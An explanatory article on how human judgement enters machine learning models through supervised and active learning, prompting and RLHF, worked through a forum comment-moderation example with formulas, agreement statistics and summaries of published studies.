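# How active learning, RLHF and generative AI bring human judgement into machine learning models

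## What it means for a person's judgement to enter a model

Machine learning is a way of building software from examples instead of hand-written rules. Many of the examples carry somebody's judgement, such as a moderator's that a comment is abusive or a doctor's that a scan is normal. In active learning, software selects the examples that people mark, so that the model learns more from a small amount of marking. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of outputs, and developers train the model towards outputs that people would probably prefer. Users of generative AI, meaning models that produce text, images or other content, can write down what they want. Each method uses human judgement to change what the model does, but the changes happen in different places and do not always last.

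The example throughout is an online forum whose operators want software to decide which comments to hide and to write a reply to each author whose comment is hidden. Hiding a comment is a yes-or-no decision, but a reply can be written in endless ways, and two quite different replies can both be good. The people who supply judgements for either job are called annotators, and a question put to one of them, such as "should this comment be hidden?", is called a query.

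### Parameters, labels and loss

The simplest useful model for hiding comments is logistic regression, which Jurafsky and Martin (2025) use to introduce the subject in *Speech and Language Processing*. The software turns a comment into a few numbers, called features, such as the counts of insulting and polite words. It multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results, and adds one more number, called the bias. Training changes the weights and the bias, which are the model's parameters.

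The resulting sum, z, can be any number, and the forum needs a probability. The logistic function supplies one:

σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The function gives 0.5 when z is 0, a value close to 1 when z is large and positive, and a value close to 0 when z is large and negative. RLHF uses the same function in the Bradley–Terry model, which applies it to the difference between two outputs' scores.

A label is an annotator's answer written as data, here 1 for "hide" and 0 for "keep". The loss measures how far the model's output is from the label. Logistic regression normally uses the cross-entropy loss, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave the annotator's answer. If the model gives "hide" a probability of 0.70 and the annotator agrees, the loss is 0.36. If the annotator says "keep", which the model gave a probability of only 0.30, the loss is 1.2.

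Training lowers the loss by gradient descent. For each weight, the slope of the loss is the predicted probability minus the label, multiplied by the feature's value. The software moves the weight a small step in the opposite direction. Jurafsky and Martin work through one step for a film review, and the same arithmetic applies to a forum comment with three insulting words and two polite ones that an annotator labels "hide". All parameters start at zero, so the model first estimates a probability of 0.5 that the comment should be hidden. The slopes are −1.5 for insults, −1.0 for polite words and −0.5 for the bias. With a step size of 0.1, the parameters become 0.15, 0.10 and 0.05, which raises the estimate to about 0.67.

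The weight on polite words rose too, because the label recorded only the annotator's verdict and training raised the weights on everything in the comment. After one label, the model treats politeness as evidence for hiding a comment, which the annotator surely did not intend. More labels would probably correct this, as annotators mark polite comments "keep" and so lower the weight.

Large models learn in much the same way, with far more parameters. A neural network resembles many logistic regressions stacked on top of each other. Gradient descent always finds the lowest loss for logistic regression, but it may not for a neural network. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes how developers first train a general-purpose model on billions or trillions of examples of text, images or audio (pre-training), then refine it in a more labour-intensive stage (post-training). Post-training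 includes RLHF and fine-tuning on examples from a particular domain.

A prompt, the text that a user gives a finished model, changes the model's output without changing its parameters. Suppose the forum's operators write "hide personal attacks, but leave harsh criticism of ideas" and send this to a language model along with each comment. The instruction becomes part of the context, the text from which the model computes its answer. If the operators remove the instruction, its influence disappears, whereas the change made by a gradient step remains until further training overwrites it. However, developers often collect feedback from users after release and use it for more fine-tuning, so a complaint typed into a chat window can eventually affect the parameters.

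### Four questions to ask of any route

The table compares the routes by who picks the query, what form the answer takes, what the answer updates, and who checks the result. It shows the typical case for the forum. It includes ordinary supervised learning, in which people label a set of examples without the model's involvement, and model-led questioning, in which a language model interviews a person about what they want.

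| Route | Who picks the query | Form of the answer | What it updates | Who checks the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised learning | Developers, often at random | A label for each comment | Parameters | Developers, on labelled comments kept out of training |
| Active learning | The model, through a scoring formula | A label for each selected comment | Parameters, and with them the next query | Developers, on labelled comments kept out of training |
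| RLHF | Developers, who sample replies from the model | A choice between two replies | Parameters of a reward model, then of the model that writes replies | The reward model during training, people afterwards |
| Prompting | The moderator, who decides what to mention | Free text | The context only | The moderator, who reads the output |
| Model-led questioning | The language model | Free text, a yes or no, or a label | The context only | The moderator, who judges fresh cases |

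Some judgements fit none of these rows. In *Segmentation, Classification and Interpretation of Breast Cancer Medical Images*, Vázquez-Lema, Mosqueira-Rey and colleagues (2024) worked with a pathologist on software for reading tissue slides. The pathologist's corrections helped the team build a better model for dividing the slides into types of tissue. For the harder task of naming the cancer's genetic subtype, the pathologist marked the regions that mattered most, but accuracy did not improve. An expert's judgement can therefore enter a model without making it more accurate. The team then asked the pathologist to assess the models' explanations, and used the assessments to help choose among model settings. This last kind of judgement selects a model without training or prompting it.

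### Passive or interactive, examples or free text

*Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (Li, Tamkin and colleagues, 2023) bases a framework on the first two questions, about the query and the answer. It treats every route as elicitation, a procedure for drawing out what a person wants. Elicitation is passive if the person supplies everything at once, and interactive if later queries can depend on earlier answers. It is example-based if the person labels cases, and free-form if the person may say anything, including instructions and reasons.

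| | Passive | Interactive |
|---|---|---|
| Example-based | Supervised learning | Active learning |
| Free-form | Prompting | Model-led questioning |

When Li and colleagues drew up this grid, they considered the bottom-right cell empty and proposed a family of methods to fill it, called generative active task elicitation. They argued that each of the older methods leaves the person responsible for making sure every relevant case is covered. A moderator who writes a prompt has to foresee awkward cases, such as a slur quoted in order to condemn it, while one who labels examples has to hope that the examples include them.

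The framework also has an objective, which states what good elicitation would achieve. Let *f* be the person's own way of deciding, *s* the specification they supply (labels, a prompt or a transcript of answers), and *f̂(s)* the model that results. The aim is to make the following as small as possible, on average over people and over the specifications they produce:

α · C(s) + β · A(f, f̂(s))

*C* is the effort required of the person, for instance the number of words typed. *A* is the distance between the person's decisions and the model's, for instance how much they differ on new cases. The constants α and β set the relative weight of the two. The 2023 text calls *A* a measure of alignment, which is confusing because *A* is to be minimised. The conference version of *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (Li, Tamkin and colleagues, 2025) makes clear that *A* is a distance and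 that lower is better.

Suppose an hour of labelling produces a model that differs from the moderator on 10% of new comments, while writing a paragraph of instructions takes five minutes and produces one that differs on 20%. Labelling takes 55 minutes longer and removes ten percentage points of disagreement, so it is the better choice only if the forum would spend more than five and a half minutes of a moderator's time to remove each point. In their experiments, Li and colleagues gave each participant five minutes and compared how well the resulting models predicted that participant's answers, rather than looking for the best balance between time and accuracy.

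The objective assumes that *f* exists before anyone asks about it, which is doubtful. One participant in the 2023 study wrote that an email address should end in ".com" or "co.uk", but later accepted one ending in ".edu". The objective also assumes one person per task, so recommending articles to Pat and recommending them to Avery are separate problems. This suits a personal news feed better than a forum, which has several moderators and needs one policy.

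### Where RLHF fits badly

The 2023 framework did not classify preference comparisons. The 2025 version classifies rating outputs on a scale and choosing the better of two outputs as passive, example-based elicitation, alongside supervised learning. Methods that actively select which comparisons to request count as interactive rather than passive, and methods that learn from verbal feedback count as free-form rather than example-based.

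This placement is reasonable for a fixed dataset of comparisons collected in advance, but it works less well for RLHF as a whole. Annotators typically judge a model's outputs, so when developers collect a new batch from a partly trained model, the earlier answers have helped determine the new queries. That makes the process interactive by the framework's own definition. A comparison also gives different information from a label. The label "hide" is the answer the forum wants for that comment, whereas an annotator can prefer reply A to reply B even if both are poor. The annotators are often not the people who will read the replies, so it is unclear whose *f* the model should match.

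Vázquez-Lema and colleagues classify RLHF as interactive. They group methods by who controls the learning process. In active learning, the system is in control and people label what it selects. In interactive machine learning, which includes RLHF, people supply information frequently and influence the learning while it is happening. In machine teaching, a domain expert is in control and uses teaching techniques to guide the model, but doesn't need machine learning skills. For example, a moderator might first show the model plain insults and leave sarcasm until later. This classification conflicts less than it seems to with the other one, because it uses "interactive" to mean close human involvement, while the other uses it to mean adaptive queries.

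Control over how a model learns is also separate from control over the final decision. Natarajan, Mathur and colleagues (2024) argue in *Human-in-the-loop or AI-in-the-loop?* that researchers often use "human-in-the-loop" for systems in which the human is in charge. They contrast a video recommender, which takes corrections from people but chooses the videos itself, with software that reminds a physician of a patient's diabetes before the physician chooses a prescription. They would keep "human-in-the-loop" for the recommender and call the physician's system "AI-in-the-loop".

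The distinction affects the fourth question, who checks the result and by what standard. If the forum's software hides comments by itself, accuracy on labelled comments is a sensible measure. If it only advises moderators, Natarajan and colleagues would look instead at its effect on the people and the process, including whether moderators decide better or faster with it and whether the forum improves. An accurate model could still fail by this second standard, for example if moderators ignored its advice.

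### When annotators disagree

The loss is calculated as if each label were correct. If two moderators label the same comment differently, one label pushes the parameters towards "hide" and the other towards "keep", and the loss for that comment is lowest at a probability of 0.5. If only one of them sees the comment, that moderator's label is still treated as fully correct, and the training data doesn't show that the other would have disagreed. Annotator agreement is therefore worth measuring before training on the labels.

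The raw percentage of agreement can flatter them. Where most comments are harmless, two people who flagged comments at random would still agree most of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. In the notation of Vanbelle, Hernandez Engelhart and Blix (2025), in *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics*, it is

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

where p_o is the observed proportion of agreement and p_e the proportion expected by chance, given how often each rater uses each answer. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no better than chance, and a negative value means worse than chance.

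Suppose two moderators read the same 100 comments. Each flags 10, and they agree on 90. By chance, they would both flag a comment 1% of the time (0.10 × 0.10) and both pass it 81% of the time (0.90 × 0.90), so the agreement expected by chance, p_e, is 0.82. Kappa is then (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.44. Both moderators flagged 5 comments, neither flagged 85, and they split on the other 10. When one moderator flagged a comment, the other had flagged it only half the time. Vanbelle and colleagues recommend reporting this figure, the proportion of positive agreement, when the category of interest is rare, because otherwise agreement on ordinary cases dominates the total.

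Kappa's own weakness is that it depends heavily on how common each answer is. If the moderators had each flagged half of the comments and still agreed on 90%, kappa would have been 0.80. *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology* shows the same effect with data on 60 animal eyes. Two examiners agreed on 53 of them, or 88%, but kappa was only 0.18 because nearly all the agreement fell in one category. Spreading the 53 agreements evenly across both categories raised kappa to 0.77. Comparing kappas from two forums with very different amounts of abuse would therefore be misleading. A high kappa also does not show that the labels are right, since two moderators with the same prejudice can agree perfectly.

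### Where an explanation can enter

An explanation is information about why a model gave an output, such as which words in a comment weighed most, which training examples resemble the comment, or which broader concepts the model used. A person can see an explanation before answering. The moderator's screen, for example, might show the comment with the model's provisional verdict and the words that led to it. This could help the moderator notice something, or it could bias the answer towards the model's. An explanation can also be used after the model has learned, when somebody examines what it learned from the labels or comparisons.

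Vázquez-Lema and colleagues list explanation among the activities that follow learning. By contrast, *Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of how people take part in training software agents through reward, divides human involvement into development, learning, evaluation and deployment, and sets out separate requirements for explanation in each.

At either point, much depends on whether the person can respond to the model's explanation. Tsiakas and Murray-Rust (2024), in *Unpacking Human-AI interactions*, distinguish explanations that only inform the user, or that the user can explore by asking further questions, from those to which the user responds with feedback that adjusts the model. In the worked example above, a moderator would agree that the comment with three insults should be hidden, but on seeing the weights would object that polite words had counted towards hiding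 it. If the explanation only informs, the weight for polite words stays at 0.10, but if the software accepts feedback on reasons as well as verdicts, the moderator can have the weight lowered without waiting for enough polite comments to come up for labelling.

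## How active learning chooses which examples a person labels

A forum receives far more comments than its moderators can label, and many of the labels would do little to improve the model. For example, if the model already gives an openly abusive comment a 0.99 probability of "hide", a moderator's "hide" label barely changes the weights. Active learning tries to choose the comments whose labels will improve the model most. This greatly reduces the number of labels needed in simple cases, but in realistic cases the saving is often modest, and random selection sometimes works better.

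### The loop, step by step

Most active learning starts from a pool, a large collection of unlabelled examples. A typical cycle for the forum, close to the one in MIT's *Growing or Compressing Datasets*, a set of lecture notes, runs as follows:

1. Moderators label a small seed set, usually chosen at random.
2. The software trains a model on the labels so far.
3. It runs the model on every comment in the pool and scores each one with an acquisition function, a formula that estimates how much a label for that comment would help.
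4. Moderators label the comments with the best scores, which then move from the pool to the training set.
5. The software retrains the model and returns to step 3, until the budget runs out or the model is accurate enough on labelled comments kept out of training.

The comments for that accuracy check should be a random sample, because the ones selected in step 3 are unusually hard. In practice, projects often stop labelling when the budget runs out. For *Reassessing Active Learning Adoption in Contemporary NLP*, Romberg, Schröder and colleagues (2025) surveyed language-processing researchers and collected details of 33 recent projects. Of these, 39% stopped for that reason, 30% after a test on held-out labels, and only 12% by an automatic stopping rule.

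*Active Learning Literature Survey* (Settles, 2009) also describes two methods that don't need a pool: stream-based selection, in which the software decides on each example as it arrives, and query synthesis, in which it makes up examples. Synthesised examples can be hard for people to label. When Baum and Lang tried query synthesis on handwritten characters in 1992, many of the generated images were hybrids that contained no recognisable symbol. The method worked much better in a biology project where a laboratory robot, rather than a person, answered the queries by running experiments on yeast. Materials cost a hundredth of what they would have for randomly generated experiments.

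### Scoring comments by uncertainty

The simplest acquisition functions pick the example on which the model is least certain, an approach called uncertainty sampling. With two possible labels, that is the comment whose probability of "hide" is closest to 0.5. With more labels there are several ways to measure uncertainty. If p₁ is the highest probability the model gives to any label and p₂ the second highest, the usual three are:

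- Least confidence: choose the comment with the highest 1 − p₁
- Margin: choose the comment with the lowest p₁ − p₂
- Entropy: choose the comment with the highest H = −Σ pₖ log₂ pₖ, summed over all the labels

Entropy, measured in bits, is 0 when the model is certain and rises as the probabilities become more equal. A prediction of 0.5 has an entropy of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 1 bit. A prediction of 0.9 has an entropy of 0.9 × 0.152 + 0.1 × 3.322 = 0.47 bits.

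With two labels, all three rules choose the same comment. Suppose the forum adds a third label, "refer to a senior moderator", and the model gives these probabilities:

| | Hide | Keep | Refer | Least confidence | Margin | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comment A | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.01 | 1.07 bits |
| Comment B | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 1.57 bits |

Margin sampling selects A because "hide" and "keep" are almost tied. The other two methods select B because the model has hardly narrowed down the options.

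Other rules estimate how a label would change the model. Expected gradient length favours the example that would produce the largest training step, averaged over its possible labels. For the logistic regression in the previous section, each slope is the prediction error times the feature's value, so the expected length is 2p(1 − p) times the length of the comment's list of feature values. This too is highest at p = 0.5, but it also grows with the word counts, so the software would tend to send moderators long comments unless developers rescaled the features. Expected error reduction more directly estimates how many mistakes the model would make after learning from a new label. The software retrains the model for every comment and every label it might receive, then estimates how many mistakes would remain. With 100,000 comments and two labels, choosing a single query takes 200,000 rounds of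 training, which is why Settles calls this perhaps the most computationally demanding approach.

### Separating ignorance from disagreement

A prediction of 0.5 can mean that the model has seen too few similar comments, or that it has seen plenty and the moderators split evenly on them. Uncertainty sampling treats the two cases alike, so it can spend much of the budget on comments that more labels won't settle.

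Query by committee handles this better. The software trains several models on the labels so far, for example by giving each a different random part of them, and asks about the comments on which the models disagree. One measure of disagreement is vote entropy:

−Σ (V(y)/C) log₂ (V(y)/C)

where C is the number of models and V(y) the number that vote for label y. A three-to-two split among five models scores 0.97 bits and a unanimous vote scores 0. A finer measure, the average Kullback–Leibler divergence, compares each model's probabilities with the committee's average and so registers how confident the votes were.

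Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011), in *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*, put the same idea in terms of information. Their method, Bayesian active learning by disagreement (BALD), keeps a probability distribution over all the parameter settings that could explain the labels so far. The best query is the one expected to reduce the entropy of that distribution most:

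H[θ | D] − E_y H[θ | D, x, y]

Here θ stands for the parameters, D for the existing labels, x for the comment and y for the label it would receive, which is still unknown, so the formula averages over the possibilities (E). Computing this directly is slow, since the software must update the whole distribution for each comment and each possible label. Houlsby and colleagues showed that the same quantity equals

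H[y | x, D] − E_θ H[y | x, θ]

The first term is the entropy of the average prediction, and the second is the average entropy of the individual settings' predictions. Both involve only the label, which has two possible values here, and neither requires retraining.

Two comments can have the same average prediction of 0.5 but different BALD scores. If every plausible setting of the parameters gives 0.5 for the first comment, its score is 1 − 1 = 0 bits, and BALD does not select it. If half the settings give 0.9 for the second comment and half give 0.1, its score is 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits, because a label would be strong evidence about which half is right. In query by committee, if the committee is drawn at random from the same distribution of parameters, its average Kullback–Leibler divergence estimates the BALD score.

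BALD measures information about the model's parameters, which the forum needs only for making predictions. *Prediction-Oriented Bayesian Active Learning* (2023) argues that reducing uncertainty about parameters can do little for the predictions that matter, because BALD ignores which inputs the model will receive. For example, a label could settle the weight of a word that forum members almost never use. Houlsby and colleagues also extended BALD to choosing pairs of items for people to compare, the kind of query used in RLHF.

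### Choosing a batch

Retraining a large neural network after every label takes too long, so most systems ask for labels in batches. The simplest method picks the highest-scoring examples, which may be nearly identical. If 50 people have posted the same ambiguous joke, all 50 copies will score highly, but after a person labels one, labels for the other 49 will add little.

*BatchBALD* (2019) solves this by scoring the batch as a whole. It replaces the single label y in the second BALD formula with all the batch's labels together:

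H[y₁, …, y_b | x₁, …, x_b, D] − E_θ H[y₁, …, y_b | x₁, …, x_b, θ]

Suppose the batch consists of two copies of the comment that scored 0.53. Adding their separate scores gives 1.06 bits, but the joint formula gives 0.74, so the second copy contributes only 0.21. A comment that scores 0.53 for an unrelated reason would contribute the full 0.53, so BatchBALD would choose it instead. *Budget-constrained Active Learning to Effectively De-censor Survival Data* (2025) still describes BatchBALD as state of the art.

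Other methods build in variety without calculating information. Greedy k-centres repeatedly picks the unlabelled comment farthest from any labelled one, so that eventually every comment has a labelled neighbour. Used alone, it ignores uncertainty. Density weighting multiplies a comment's uncertainty score by its average similarity to the rest of the pool, raised to a power β that sets how much similarity counts. This avoids outliers, such as a comment in a language nobody else on the forum writes. The model is uncertain about these comments but would learn almost nothing useful from them.

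Scoring millions of comments in every round takes a lot of computation. One remedy in the MIT notes is to score only the nearest neighbours of comments already labelled. Azeemi, Qazi and Raza (2026), in *Language Model-Driven Data Pruning Enables Efficient Active Learning*, shrink the pool before scoring it. A very small language model ranks the texts by how predictable they are, and a larger one, with two billion parameters, judges whether some of the less predictable texts are suitable for training. This cut the total time by up to 74% compared with other methods that score texts with large language models. The researchers wanted, in part, to avoid keeping experts waiting between rounds, although more than half of the respondents to Romberg and colleagues' survey would accept a day's wait.

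### The classic case: ten labels for 1,000 comments

The best argument for active learning is a simple example. Suppose 1,000 comments are arranged from mildest to harshest, and a single cut-off separates those the forum should keep from those it should hide. The cut-off can fall in any of 1,001 places.

The software first shows the moderator comment 500. If the moderator answers "keep", all the milder comments must be "keep" too, and the next query is comment 750. If the answer is "hide", the next query is comment 250. Each answer halves the number of places where the cut-off could be, and since 2¹⁰ is 1,024, ten labels are enough to find it exactly. Ten labels on randomly chosen comments would, on average, only narrow the cut-off to a range of more than 100 comments, and finding it exactly by random labelling would take most of the 1,000.

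In general, random labelling needs about 1/ε labels to reach an error rate of ε, while binary search needs about log₂(1/ε). Dasgupta points out in *Two faces of active learning* that a task that takes a million random labels would take about 20 well-chosen ones. The saving is exponential because each additional label in binary search halves the error.

### Why the exponential saving disappears

Binary search never rechecks an earlier answer. If the true cut-off is at comment 700 and the moderator wrongly answers "hide" for comment 500, all later queries are below 500, and the finished model hides 200 comments that it should keep. A moderator who gets one query in ten wrong on average has a 35% chance of answering all ten correctly.

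Asking several moderators about each comment would correct occasional slips but require more labels. Mistakes that cluster around the cut-off are a bigger problem. Moderators will often disagree about comments 699 and 701 because they are almost equally harsh, and most of the comments selected for labelling come from this region. Dasgupta simulated both kinds of error and describes noise near the boundary as more challenging, because the region that could still contain the boundary gets noisier as it shrinks.

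A mathematical result shows how much is lost. Let ν be the lowest error rate that any model of the chosen type could achieve, ε the additional error the forum will tolerate, and d a measure of how flexible that type of model is (its VC dimension). Ignoring constants, there are always some data for which active learning needs at least

dν² / ε²

labels, whereas the corresponding figure for random labelling is dν / ε². With ν at 10% and ε at 1%, that is 100d labels against 1,000d. A tenfold saving is still well worth having, but it is no longer exponential. Halving ε now quadruples the number of labels, whereas in the noiseless search it costs just one more.

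Using the wrong type of model has the same effect as noise, because ν is above zero whenever no available model can express the moderators' rule. For example, moderators may consistently hide harsh comments except those that quote someone else. If a model's only input is a harshness score, it can't distinguish those exceptions from mistakes.

Having many features also limits active learning, but for a different reason. The answer about comment 500 settled hundreds of others because all the comments lay on one line. Comments described by thousands of word counts don't lie on one line, and one label only rules out some combinations of weights. Dasgupta gives a simulation with ten features in which the best possible linear model had an error rate of 5%. Active learning had no advantage until the error had fallen to about 8%. After 50 labels, it reached an error rate that random labelling would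 need about 500 labels to match, so the tenfold saving applied only to the last three percentage points. The simulated learner also used information about the best model that no real learner would have.

Suppose the forum wants to hide a narrow band of comments that makes up 1% of the total. Even on a line, the software must find one comment in the band before it can use binary search to find the edges. Labels on comments outside the band don't show where it is, and random labelling will need about 100 attempts to find a comment inside it.

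### What a confident model never asks about

Active learning changes the data that the model learns from. The seed set resembles the forum, but the comments added later are there because an earlier version of the model was unsure of them. This is sampling bias, which Dasgupta considers the most fundamental challenge in active learning. The example he uses to illustrate it adapts easily to the forum. Comments again lie on a scale of harshness, in four groups:

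| Group, from mildest to harshest | Share of comments | Moderators' decision |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary conversation | 45% | Keep |
| Coded slurs in mild language | 5% | Hide |
| Blunt criticism | 5% | Keep the milder half, hide the rest |
| Open abuse | 45% | Hide |

The best single cut-off lies just below the coded slurs. It wrongly hides the milder half of the blunt criticism, giving an error rate of 2.5%. But a random seed set of ten comments has a 35% chance of coming entirely from the two large groups. In that case the first cut-off and every later query fall between them, among the blunt criticism. The cut-off gradually settles in the middle of that group, where the error rate is 5% and every error is a coded slur that the software keeps. More labels don't help, because the model classifies the slurs with high confidence and so never selects them for labelling. Random labelling would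 eventually have included them.

The worked example in the previous section has the same problem. After one label, the model had positive weights for both insulting and polite words. It gives a 0.51 probability of deserving to be hidden to a comment with neither, and 0.74 to a comment with ten polite words and no insults. The second prediction is far worse, but uncertainty sampling would select the first comment for labelling. This is called the cold-start problem. Early in training, the model has not learned enough for its uncertainty scores to be useful.

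One remedy is to keep every model that remains plausible, rather than only the best, and to ask a person to label any comment that two of them classify differently. In the four-group example, every cut-off between the two large groups stays plausible at first, so the software asks for labels on the coded slurs. *Importance Weighted Active Learning*, by Beygelzimer, Dasgupta and Langford, corrects the bias by weighting the labels. The software selects comments at random but with unequal probabilities, and weights each label by the inverse of its comment's chance of selection, so the label on a comment with a one-in-ten chance counts ten times. This keeps the training data representative on average, provided every comment has some chance of selection.

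Dasgupta also describes a method that groups similar comments into clusters. The software may choose a cluster, but must pick the comment within it at random, and it splits any cluster whose labels turn out to be mixed. This works well if the clusters happen to match the labels. In a test, 10,000 images of handwritten digits could be divided into 50 clusters so that giving every image its cluster's most common label was right for 88% of them. These safeguards make the software focus less on the most informative comments, which reduces the potential saving.

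None of them fully removes the dependence on the original model. Comments chosen because a logistic regression's predictions for them were uncertain may be poor training data for the neural network that replaces it a year later. A random sample would not have this weakness. In Romberg and colleagues' survey, 15% of respondents gave dependence between the dataset and the model as a reason active learning had been less effective than it could have been.

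### Hard questions for fallible annotators

The comments that confuse a model often confuse people too. Users of active learning told Romberg and colleagues that hard cases were their biggest obstacle, followed by coordinating several annotators. A forum that measures kappa only on comments the model selected will therefore probably underestimate how well its moderators agree across all comments.

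In theory BALD avoids comments that are simply ambiguous, but only if its model already represents the ambiguity correctly. No acquisition function will detect a moderator who makes the same mistake every time, because the labels will look consistent. Gonsior, Rieß and colleagues (2025), in *Survey of Active Learning Hyperparameters*, report that an earlier comparison under noisy labels found no strategy more robust than the others. They suggest clearer labelling guidelines or several annotators per example. With three annotators per comment, a budget of 300 labels covers 100 comments instead of 300.

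### Google's ads-safety study

Krause and Chang (2025), in *Achieving 10,000x training data reduction with high-fidelity labels*, describe a system from Google's advertising team for detecting ads that break policy, such as clickbait. Fewer than 1% of the ads in ordinary traffic are clickbait, so experts who labelled a random sample would mostly see harmless ads.

A language model with no special training first labels a large set of ads as clickbait or benign, based on a description of clickbait. The software then clusters the two sets separately and finds where a clickbait cluster overlaps a benign one. To select ads the model has trouble classifying, it looks within each overlap for pairs that are very similar but have different labels, and sends them to experts. If there are too many pairs, it gives priority to those that cover more of the range of ads.

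The team splits the experts' labels at random, using one part to fine-tune the model and the other to test it. The team then starts the next round with the fine-tuned model. The process stops when the model agrees with the experts as well as they agree with each other, or stops improving. The team measures agreement with Cohen's kappa because it does not assume that an ambiguous ad has a single correct label.

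Krause and Chang tested this on two tasks, one harder than the other, with two versions of Google's Gemini Nano model. The selected sets had about 250 training examples for the harder task, gathered over five rounds, and 400 or 450 for the easier one (the report gives both figures), gathered over six. For comparison, they fine-tuned the same models on about 100,000 crowdsourced labels per task. The table shows the kappa between each model and the experts.

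| Task | Model size (parameters) | Crowdsourced labels | Selected ads, expert labels | Agreement among experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easier | 1.8 billion | .24 | .25 | .81 |
| Easier | 3.25 billion | .36 | .56 | .81 |
| Harder | 1.8 billion | .13 | .13 | .78 |
| Harder | 3.25 billion | .23 | .38 | .78 |

The larger model improved by 55–65% in relative terms. The smaller one showed essentially no improvement, but it did as well with a few hundred labels as with 100,000. All four models stopped improving while their agreement with the experts was still well below the experts' agreement with each other. These experiments cut the number of labels by a factor of 220 to 400. The 10,000-fold figure in the title refers to larger models that Google uses in production, for which Krause and Chang give no detailed results.

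The gain may not come from the selection alone, because the quality of the labels and the mix of examples changed at the same time. The crowdsourced labels had a kappa with the experts of only .59 on the easier task and .41 on the harder one. Krause and Chang say that their method reliably beats crowdsourced data only when label quality is above about .8, which suggests that selection is not enough on its own. The share of policy-breaking ads also rose from about 5% to about 40%.

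Separating these effects would take further comparisons. One would train a model on crowdsourced labels for the selected ads. The team apparently had these labels, since it compared them with the experts', but it did not report results for such a model. Another would have the experts label a random sample of the same size. Fewer than 1% of ads were clickbait, so 450 random ads would include at most four or five examples, and part of the benefit of selection may be that it finds rare cases. The test ads came from the same selection process, so the scores measure performance on confusing ads rather than on ordinary traffic.

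### Does it beat random sampling?

In one encouraging early demonstration, reported by Settles, a logistic regression model learned to tell online posts about baseball from posts about hockey. After 30 labels, it was 81% accurate with uncertainty sampling and 73% accurate with random sampling.

Later comparisons are much less consistent. Gonsior and colleagues cite one from 2013 in which random sampling beat most active learning strategies in 89% of experiments, and several others in which no strategy beat random sampling on every dataset. To find out why such studies contradict each other, they ran 28 implementations of active learning strategies on 92 datasets, varying the batch size, the seed set, the type of model and other settings, about 4.6 million combinations in all.

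They found that a comparison based on fewer than about 2,000 varied combinations could easily rank the strategies differently from the full experiment. They estimate that five of the 17 earlier comparisons they list were smaller than that. Programming details also mattered, sometimes more than the choice of strategy. Two implementations of one strategy, QUIRE, produced results with a correlation of only 44.5%. The choice of seed set had surprisingly little effect on the overall results, which suggests that the worst kind of cold start is uncommon. However, an average over millions of runs could hide individual failures.

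Werner, Schmidt-Thieme and Yalavarthi (2025), in *The Role of Active Learning in Modern Machine Learning*, compared active learning with other ways of coping with few labels. On three sets of images, active learning improved on random sampling by only 1–4%. Pretraining and data augmentation, which adds altered copies of the labelled images, are less demanding and improved on random sampling by up to 60%. Active learning still helped a little when added to both. Only margin sampling and two more elaborate methods, BADGE and GALAXY, performed consistently, while methods based purely on diversity sometimes did no better than random sampling. Werner and colleagues recommend active learning only for the last few percentage points of accuracy. A forum that starts from a language model already has most of the benefit of pretraining, so it should probably expect a similarly small gain from active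 learning, unless abusive comments are so rare that a random sample would contain hardly any.

*Active Learning for Biodiversity Monitoring* (2026), a review of wildlife monitoring, also found that active learning can do no better than random sampling, or do worse, when there are few initial labels, when batches are large, or when the data change over time. The failures it describes came from strategies that chose examples only by uncertainty or only by diversity, and the largest gains came from combining the two. It calls the lack of a random baseline a critical flaw in any evaluation.

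### Have large language models made it obsolete?

Most of the researchers whom Romberg and colleagues surveyed still saw a need to choose examples for people to label, even though a language model can now label comments from a written description. The survey received 144 complete responses between December 2024 and January 2025. Among the 138 people who had at some point lacked labelled data, 80% agreed that many problems would still require supervised learning, and 94% agreed that labelled data remained a limiting factor. Only 30% considered AI-generated training data a viable solution for their own tasks.

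The 63 respondents who had used active learning were mostly positive about it. The people who ran the 33 recent projects called 91% of them successful, but only 67% of respondents judged that active learning had been effective. Most projects used uncertainty sampling with small language models such as BERT, and two used a model with more than a billion parameters. Among respondents who had never tried active learning, 49% gave a lack of expertise as a reason and 14% gave doubt that it works.

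These figures probably make active learning look more successful than it is. The survey team recruited partly by writing to 601 people who had published papers on active learning, and those whose projects failed may have been less inclined to reply. Language models have also improved a lot since January 2025, so the low opinion of generated data may be out of date. The Google study suggests that the two approaches can work together, with a language model sorting most of the material and experts judging the confusing cases.

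Respondents also complained that they could not predict how much labelling active learning would save, a complaint researchers had already made in a similar survey in 2009. The forum could measure its own saving by also labelling a random set of comments and comparing models trained on each set, but this would require some of the labelling it was trying to avoid.

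## How RLHF turns comparisons into training

When the forum replies to the author of a hidden comment, there is no single right reply to use as a label, so developers can instead ask moderators which of two replies is better. In RLHF, developers train a reward model to predict these choices, then train the language model to write replies that the reward model scores highly.

### Why people compare

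The forum's moderators would often find it much easier to choose between two draft replies than to write example replies themselves. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that good examples are slow and expensive to write, and that qualities such as politeness rarely have one correct version. People can also judge things they can't do themselves. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) wanted to train simulated robots to move in ways that a person could recognise as right but would struggle to demonstrate.

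People can also give scores, but one moderator's seven out of ten may be another's five. Christiano and colleagues found that people were much more consistent when comparing than when scoring. In tests with computer-generated feedback, comparisons also trained the robots better, because the scores varied widely in size. On Atari games, neither was consistently better.

Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, set out how several kinds of feedback can train a reward model:

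| Feedback | What the person supplies | How the reward model uses it |
|---|---|---|
| Rating | A score, here from 1 to 10 | Learns to predict the score |
| Comparison | A choice between two outputs | Learns to score the chosen one higher |
| Demonstration | An example of ideal behaviour | Learns to score it above random behaviour |
| Correction | An improved version of an output | Learns to score it above the original |

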